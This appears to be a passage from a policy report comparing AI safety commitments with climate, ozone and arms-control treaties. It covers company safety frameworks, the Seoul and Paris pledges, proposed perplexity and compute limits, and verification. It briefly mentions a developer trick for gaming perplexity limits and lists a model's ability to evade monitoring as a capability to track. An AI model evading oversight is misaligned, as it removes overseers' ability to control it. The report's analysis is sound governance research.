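Governments could accept this loss of control because they had agreed to it in advance and within narrow limits. A state that ratified the protocol knew that other states might later change the amounts and dates for listed substances, but that they could not add a new substance to its obligations without its consent. The double majority meant that neither rich nor poor countries could be outvoted as a group. The Parties have never needed to vote, but the possibility of a vote may have helped them agree, since a government that could be outvoted has a reason to compromise.

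New START had a weaker version of the same idea. Its joint commission could change technical details without ratification, provided the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations", so it could modify inspection procedures but not lower the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. The commission decided by consensus, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a study of security agreements, so when Russia stopped attending, it could no longer modify the procedures either.

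The ozone problem also made tighter limits easier to accept. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and some were developing substitutes they could sell once the old products disappeared. Industry experts on the technology panels could tell governments which uses had workable alternatives and which needed exemptions. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries paid their conversion costs. The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled substances with countries that stayed out, so a company could not easily escape the limits by moving its factory. Fossil fuels had no comparable substitutes in the 1990s, which is a large part of why the same governments could not repeat the success in Kyoto.

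These conditions matter at least as much as the voting rule. If tighter limits had threatened a country's whole energy supply, its government would probably have refused to join a treaty that let others impose them, or left when they did. Some states may also have constitutional objections. In 2006 a US appeals court declined to treat as enforceable law a later decision of the Montreal Parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The ruling did not concern an adjustment, but the judges' worry about giving lawmaking power to an international meeting could apply to adjustments too.

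Adjustments can also create a bad incentive before they take effect. In 2007 the Parties agreed to freeze developing countries' use of HCFCs, a milder group of ozone-depleting gases, from 2013. They set the level at average consumption in 2009 and 2010, so a country could raise its future allowance by using more in those two years. Using past years would have removed this incentive but penalised countries that had only just begun to industrialise.

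The procedure's main weakness is that it applies only to listed substances. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFCs were not on the list, so no adjustment could restrict them. Governments first proposed adding them in 2009, adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016 and then had to ratify it one by one. The United States did so in 2022.

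## How AI commitments are made and revised today

No treaty sets limits on frontier AI that governments could adjust, extend or let expire. Companies have made voluntary promises, some of them with governments, and organisations have started reports, expert panels and meetings. Some of these do for AI roughly what NDCs, transparency reports or the IPCC do for the climate, although nobody designed them to fit together.

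### Promises made in Seoul and Paris

The closest equivalent to a round of NDCs came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The twenty included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would test for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

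As with NDCs, the signatories all agreed to publish a framework, but each wrote its own contents. Twelve of the twenty had published one by March 2025, about a month after the deadline, and several did so only in the last days before the summit. That is a far better record than under the Paris Agreement, where 7% of Parties filed their new NDCs on time. But the companies had volunteered, and their policy documents didn't need approval from a cabinet or parliament. No official body contacted the other eight, and nonprofit researchers did most of the tracking of who had published.

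Governments and companies made the next large set of promises on 9 November 2026, when President Macron gathered them for the Paris Call. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

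None of the promises in the Paris Call has a deadline, and the text does not provide for a review, so there is no date on which anyone could find that a signatory has failed. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published its framework. Some of the Paris promises also give signatories a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

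The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories of the declaration. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Canada's list had six states and ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the difference. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

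Only five of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul also signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Paris Call mentions the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not report whether anyone had kept them. The other fifteen companies have no second pledge to compare with the first. Even for the five, the two texts cover such different things that it would be hard to judge whether the second goes further.

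### How companies rewrite their own rules

Most of the actual revision happens inside companies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the Seoul commitments, is the best-documented case because the company keeps the old versions online and publishes a log of changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, or one about every four months. These are some of the changes recorded in Anthropic's log and in the policy itself:

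| Version | Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full evaluations at least every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop several kinds of insider | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more promise to pause, but regular risk reports and public goals | Both |
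| 3.2 | April 2026 | More outside control over who reviews the risk reports | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Hard to tell |

The first of these changes came after Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days late and concluded that a three-month interval led to rushed testing. A longer interval may well produce better tests, but the company also solved its compliance problem by changing the rule.

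Version 2.2 is a clearer case of loosening. It narrowed the security standard that protects a model from theft once the model reaches a certain level of danger. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. A new footnote excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later, it applied the standard to a model for the first time and had to meet only the narrower requirement. Perhaps no company could have stopped the newly excluded insiders in 2025, in which case the original standard promised too much.

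The largest change came with version 3.0. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote in the original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024, Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and the company added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

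Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Conditional cooperators in the laboratory games had the same worry. Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with two conditional ones. First, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it does. Second, it will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic decides for itself whether either condition holds, and expects to often lack the information to be sure.

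GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but did not lower any existing safeguards. Comparing only the safeguards in place would therefore miss a large step back in what the company had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

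A company can also do more than it has promised. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The old policy might have required something similar. Competitors and governments could have planned around a requirement, but they cannot rely on a pause that the company may end whenever it chooses.

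Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic chose the outside reviewers of its risk reports and only had to consult its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to be independent of the company's investors. Version 3.2 tightened the policy by giving the trust "the power to approve our selection of external reviewers" and letting it request reviews. This makes it harder for the company to pick a lenient reviewer, but it does not strengthen any safeguard.

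Other leading companies have also loosened some commitments and strengthened others. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause rests on the same reasoning as Anthropic's version 3.0, so at least two leading companies have made their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

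These revisions are quick because they need nobody else's consent. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so a government or competitor that relied on one of its promises could learn of the promise's removal that same day. Under the Montreal Protocol, Parties receive a proposed adjustment six months before they decide on it.

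### Goals that a company grades itself

Version 3.0 also introduced something close to a small ratchet cycle. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals, reports on whether it has met them and then sets new ones. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will try not to revise them "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them". Of the existing AI commitments described here, this is the closest to a progression rule, though Anthropic could still weaken a goal if it gave another reason, such as a new understanding of the risk.

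In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. It aimed to do this by 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran between April and September. It had met two other goals by April and replaced one of them with more detailed ones.

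Meeting a goal three months early could mean that the work went well or that the goal was easy. Rogelj found the same ambiguity in countries that overachieve their NDCs. The company chose the goal, did the work and graded the result itself. But it published the original wording and its level of confidence in advance, which gives outsiders more information than many governments provide with their climate pledges.

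### Reports with the key evidence blacked out

The main international reporting system comes from the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Common questions make the answers easier to compare, as the shared rules for biennial transparency reports do. But taking part is voluntary, the answers are mostly descriptions rather than measurements, and no team of experts checks them.

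Anthropic, acting on its own, reports more often. It has promised a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Readers can therefore see that the standard has changed, as well as how the company performed against it.

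Commercial secrecy limits outside checks of such reports. In autumn 2026 the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with unusually good access to the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work. This concern is legitimate, since publishing a faster training method could increase the risk that the assessment was meant to measure. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement of the evidence, and METR says that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

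Anthropic has also proposed figures that every leading developer could publish. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. One company's figures cannot show what the whole industry is doing, but if others adopted the same measures, the industry would have the beginnings of a common reporting format.

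### Experts and meetings on separate calendars

Existing institutions are best at providing evidence. Governments at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The experts control the text, so governments cannot delay it as they can an IPCC report.

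In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second source of evidence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They present their work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in May 2027. The panel is the only AI institution that formally presents evidence to a meeting of nearly all governments.

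Neither group of experts has the task of adding up what companies and governments have promised and comparing the total with a goal, as the global stocktake does. This would be hard because governments have not agreed on a goal for AI equivalent to the 1.5 °C limit, and safety frameworks have no common unit like tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The AI summits are a separate process. Bletchley Park and Seoul hosted the first two, Paris hosted the third in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted the fourth in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next one in 2027. Each host sets its own agenda. The first summit was about safety, the Paris summit about "action", and the New Delhi summit about "impact". In New Delhi, companies made new voluntary commitments, mainly to share data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These may be useful, but they did not update the risk thresholds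 that companies had promised in Seoul.

Governments that want to follow up on the Paris Call may have to use another forum. Britain intends to take international AI standards to the G20 summit in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). More forums give a willing government more chances to raise the subject, but a company that ignores a promise made at one summit may not be held to it if the next host has other priorities.

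### Limits that would move with safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on AI that were designed to change. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, broadened the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each successive threshold.

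Unlike the limits in Kyoto and New START, the ones Pachocki proposed would have no end date. Each would remain until somebody showed that the next step was safe, so a delay in safety research would keep it in force longer. Limits in a ratchet cycle become stricter over time, whereas Pachocki's would allow developers increasingly capable models, provided that the safeguards improved.

Neither proposal specifies who decides when a milestone has been reached, at least in the parts that commentators have discussed. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is a little harsh, since a principle has to come before a numerical limit. But a developer could accept both principles today without giving up any model it plans to build.

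#### How perplexity works as a yardstick

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the *N* words that actually follow the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would limit capability by promising not to let perplexity fall below a set level. In practice, models work with fragments of words, and developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

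Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI's figures go back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called the release of these figures a valuable contribution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December. Within two weeks and without a treaty, two competitors had shared data that such companies rarely disclose.

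Kaplan nonetheless saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica give his examples from OpenAI's models, with scores on a combined measure of capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
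| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable by 12 points.

His second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Suppose a developer adds a meaningless symbol to the model's vocabulary and makes the model give it half of the total probability every time. The symbol never occurs in real text, so every correct word gets half its former probability, and the perplexity doubles from 8 to 16. Anyone can recover the original model by ignoring the symbol. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect subtler versions. They add that it may be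 unclear what counts as gaming, for instance if a company changes how it divides text into fragments for its own reasons.

The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan wants developers to also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measure their rivals adopt, but the examples in the table do not depend on anyone's motives.

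Pachocki had anticipated part of this criticism, listing four difficulties: comparing companies, connecting perplexity with tests of actual dangers, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues, who make AI forecasts, think the first is manageable because a third party could test every company's models on the same text.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit is relaxed or broken. While it holds, companies can keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit is then relaxed, even slightly, or one company breaks it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Finke has a similar concern about limits with an end date. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on training methods, which would be much harder to verify. They still think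 a perplexity limit with a reasonable adjudicator would help, partly because once developers had a standard, they could amend it.

### Which parts of a cycle exist

Set beside the parts of the Paris Agreement's cycle, the existing arrangements for AI look like this:

| Function | Under the Paris Agreement | For frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | NDCs | Company frameworks, Paris Call | A second round on the same subject, and most governments |
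| Reports | Biennial transparency reports | Hiroshima questionnaire, company risk reports | Common figures and a duty to report |
| Evidence | IPCC reports and others | International AI Safety Report, UN panel | Little |
| Collective review | Global stocktake | None | An agreed goal and someone to compare promises with it |
| Meetings | CMA | UN Global Dialogue, summits | Authority over the pledges |
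| Progression | Article 4.3 | Anthropic's aim for its own goals | A rule that covers more than one company |
| Response to evidence | Next NDC must explain how the stocktake informed it | None | A duty to respond |

No joint commitment contains a progression rule. The signatories in Seoul did not promise that later versions of their frameworks would be at least as strict as the first, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since given themselves more leeway. A rule against weakening might have prevented Anthropic from removing its promise to pause. It might also have led the company to promise less in its 2023 policy, since it proved unwilling to keep that promise while its rivals made no similar one. The rule would also be difficult to apply. In Version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gave up a strict limit and took on new reporting duties, and there is no common unit for deciding whether the combined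 change is progress.

Those who make AI commitments have no duty, even a weak one, to respond to new evidence with a new pledge. The UN panel reports to governments at the Global Dialogue, but companies made most of the detailed pledges, and they do not have to respond. When the International AI Safety Report describes a new danger, no signatory of the Seoul commitments has to revise its framework or explain why the existing one is still adequate.

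Domestic law comes closer to the Paris Agreement's cycle than any international AI arrangement does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and give reasons when they change it substantially. A company could comply while weakening its framework, as long as it published its reasons. But the law does set a regular schedule for reviewing commitments, which the signatories of the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call never set for themselves.

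## Whether a pledge cycle would work for AI commitments

Several writers want to fill the gaps in AI commitments by copying the Paris Agreement. Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, describes AI as advancing much faster than society can adapt. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she proposes a framework with evolving commitments, broad participation and regular reviews that would strengthen the rules over time.

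Palacio takes only half of her design from climate policy, however. Where states do not trust one another, she wants to add the testing, limits and verification used in nuclear agreements, along with political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored". Her agreement would also make incident reporting mandatory. It would be much stricter than the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee can do little more than write letters. Some governments joined Paris because it demanded little, and they might not join a stricter version.

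The usual argument for the Paris model is that it attracts members. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* agrees that imposing goals on states does not bring more of them in, but argues that leaving the goals entirely to them does not produce results. It therefore suggests a hybrid, with separate layers for different uses of AI, gradual implementation and technical help for developing countries.

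Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful. It warns of free riding and notes that governments may hesitate to criticise others for fear of drawing attention to their own failures. China and the United States may be even less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions, because each sees AI as part of a strategic contest. The article observes that most experts who compare the two fields recommend a scientific body like the IPCC rather than a treaty. AI already has two such bodies, so governments have copied the least demanding part of the climate system.

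Tamminen also draws on experience with climate change in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (2026). But in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas warn that many proposals for AI institutions rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies" and risk copying arrangements that do not fit AI. They prefer a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general obligations and adds detailed protocols later, as the UNFCCC did. Many such conventions have achieved little, so theirs would include specific obligations from the start on any issue where states already agree.

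### Joint limits with inspectors

Other writers think severe risks call for limits that states set together and check. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that a company with stricter standards than its rivals falls behind them, so voluntary limits reward companies that ignore them. Fauchet still expects any standard to need revision within a year or two. Supporters of joint limits and of pledges thus agree that commitments must change often but disagree about who should set them.

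Most drafts of joint limits are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable, and training them requires large numbers of specialised chips that inspectors can find. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed these drafts and proposed their own conditional AI safety treaty. Under this treaty, AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to make the developer pause.

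The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would start below the scale at which companies were already training models. Member states would also restrict research into better training methods and could, as a last resort, use force against data centres that break the rules. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist and call their numbers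 guesses.

The draft AI agreement has its own review cycle. A technical body would test models trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds were still low enough, and all members would meet every three years. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for 30 days. This connects evidence to action more directly than the Paris Agreement, under which the stocktake's findings do not change any Party's pledge.

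After those 30 days, however, the United States and China would both have to approve the change. Scher and colleagues see this consensus rule as protection against pressure to weaken the agreement. But it also lets either government block any tightening of the agreement, and leaving a compute threshold unchanged amounts to loosening it.

### Five years or no end date

Finke considers how a cap on training compute should end, assuming the NATO countries and China have signed it. Finke surveyed eight treaties or treaty families, including New START's predecessor and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose.

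Finke rates a fixed term highly on precedent and on how easily members can verify that it has ended, but poorly on accuracy, because the date can arrive without AI having become safer. Finke therefore combines a date with conditions that experts would write later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

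Scher and colleagues would set no end date for their agreement. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a great deal but could be too short, because nobody knows how long the underlying safety problems will take to solve. Under Finke's design, the cap would disappear after seven years if negotiators failed twice, and by then developers may have much better methods than they had when the cap began.

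The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider overtake a member still waiting to leave. If no outsider could compete, Finke would drop the withdrawal clause.

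Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, the same as the Paris Agreement, but the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. That would reassure the remaining members, but it would also make lawful withdrawal so burdensome that a government determined to leave might break the agreement instead. This fits Finke's observation that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. A four-month exit, however, would give the other members hardly any time to respond.

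### What a stocktake of AI could add up

Tonnes of carbon dioxide can be added together because a tonne from Indonesia warms the planet as much as a tonne from Canada. A total of training operations means little, because a hundred models trained with 10²⁴ operations each use as much computing as one trained with 10²⁶ but are unlikely to have its abilities. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals that would start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that operations correspond only loosely to danger.

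An AI stocktake could still report what share of large training runs developers had announced in advance, how many of the resulting models outside testers had examined, and how long companies took to disclose serious incidents. These figures would measure whether Parties are keeping their commitments to report and test, although they would not measure risk. Parties could agree on a collective goal for each, such as advance notice of every training run above the threshold.

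Progress is harder to define for AI than for climate policy, where a lower emissions target is nearly always more ambitious. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts in a test can significantly alter a model's results. A Party that promised in 2027 to run a particular test might find by 2030 that the test measured little of value, but a no-decrease rule would require the Party to keep running it. Stricter limits also delay AI's benefits, and poorer countries may fear that limits will stop them from catching up. Finke adds that some groups might spend money to keep a limit in place after AI had become safe.

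However, mistakes that make a commitment too loose can be harder to reverse than mistakes that make it too strict. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because anyone can copy the files. Governments can raise a threshold that turns out to be too low, even if they have lost several years of benefits. This supports making commitments harder to loosen than to tighten, but not forbidding Parties from loosening them. For instance, a Party could replace an obsolete test if independent reviewers confirmed that the new one protected people at least as well. The reviewers would need good judgement, since even the changes to one company's safety policy have been hard to classify as tighter or looser.

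### Five companies cannot hide like 195 Parties

The global stocktake could avoid naming individual governments partly because so many of them shared the shortfall. Far fewer states and companies develop frontier AI. A finding that leading developers had announced only half of their largest training runs would concern perhaps five companies, and informed readers could guess which ones.

The leading AI countries would therefore find it harder than large emitters do to hide behind a collective review, but they would also have more reason to block its findings. Under a consensus rule, the United States or China could do so alone. Countries could also use vague wording to avoid responsibility. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, published by Government.nl, states that no country, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". This is true, but a stocktake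 worded this way would hold nobody in particular responsible for a failure.

An AI stocktake would do better to report on each state and company by name, with independent authors who could publish without anyone's approval. Companies might share less as a result, which the stocktake could partly address by keeping the technical evidence in their reports confidential where necessary. It could still disclose whether each company published its report by the promised date.

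### When one member stays out

If one country leaves the Paris Agreement, other countries' emissions cuts still reduce warming. Scher and colleagues think AI is different because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before the next competitor did.

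Some AI risks add up somewhat like emissions, so cuts by some developers help even if others do nothing. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If four of them halve their own risk and the fifth does nothing, it falls to about 5.9%. But suppose a disaster follows whenever anybody builds a certain kind of model, and all five are on course to build it. Restraint by four then only delays the disaster, unless they use the delay to find a safeguard or to stop the fifth.

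Critics of AI pledges usually have model-building in mind, while supporters tend to think of a wider range of harms, from cyberattacks to faulty medical advice. Both kinds of risk probably exist. When countries share a risk and each adds to it, voluntary pledges with many members can be worthwhile even if a large country stays out. A pledge to hold back from a particular capability is worth much less unless the main competitors join, and the government making it knows this.

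### Finding chips and knowing what they do

Governments could verify some AI commitments better than they can verify climate policies. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial records as the most feasible methods of checking, followed by remote sensing and inspections, with monitoring devices built into the chips last.

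Finding a data centre is easier than learning what happens inside it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility open to inspectors. Members that suspected a hidden site could request an inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to the request, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft relies on each country's intelligence services to make up for this.

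Training is also much easier to monitor than use. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. A limit on training therefore has to prevent the first violation. A country that misses an emission target, by contrast, can still cut more in the following years.

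Barnett considers some obstacles reversible, including a government's refusal to accept verification, since the government can change its mind. Better training methods are an irreversible obstacle because researchers cannot unlearn them. Governments that expect to want limits later therefore have reason to start tracking chips now, even while they disagree about the limits.

### A promise kept that covers less every year

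Suppose a Party pledges to notify the others of every training run above 10²⁶ operations and never to raise that threshold. The figure is realistic, since the Biden administration used it for a reporting rule in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. Suppose also that developers currently need 10²⁶ operations to produce a model with some dangerous capability. At first, the pledge covers every run that could produce such a model.

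Better methods and data then reduce the number of operations needed. If the number falls by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years it is

10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 and puts an 80% chance on a value between 2 and 50. Many earlier studies found a value near 3. The capability would then need this many times fewer operations:

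| Yearly fall | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times, low end of Ho's range | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 times, earlier studies | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| 10 times, Ho's best guess | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 times, high end of Ho's range | 50 | 125,000 | 312,500,000 |

By Ho's best guess, the requirement falls to 10²¹ operations after five years. If the Party still reports only runs above 10²⁶, it has done exactly what it promised, and it could even satisfy a progression rule by lowering its reporting threshold to 9.9 × 10²⁵.

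Growing budgets partly offset this. Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so more developers cross a fixed threshold over time, but they may cross it too late. Suppose a smaller developer's largest run uses 10²⁴ operations today and grows fivefold a year. If the compute required for the dangerous capability falls tenfold a year, the developer can produce it after about 14 months, with a run of roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its runs do not reach the 10²⁶ threshold until about month 34. For 20 months, it could train such models without the Party having to notify anyone. If the requirement fell only threefold a year, the gap would still be 14 months.

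#### How fast the requirement really falls

Estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ partly because they measure different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates of efficiency gains at fixed performance on a given task. One is 3.22 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Another study found that the compute needed to train language models to a given level halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

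Higher figures come from tracking which model first reached each level of capability with the least compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used this method with recent models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and found a median of about 10, but individual results ranged from 2 to 400, and the researchers called the method quite unreliable. Ho also warns that public data are thin and that developers may tune models to the tests.

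*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments Ho describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. A small developer would gain less from such changes than the averages suggest, so the notification pledge might weaken more slowly than the table shows.

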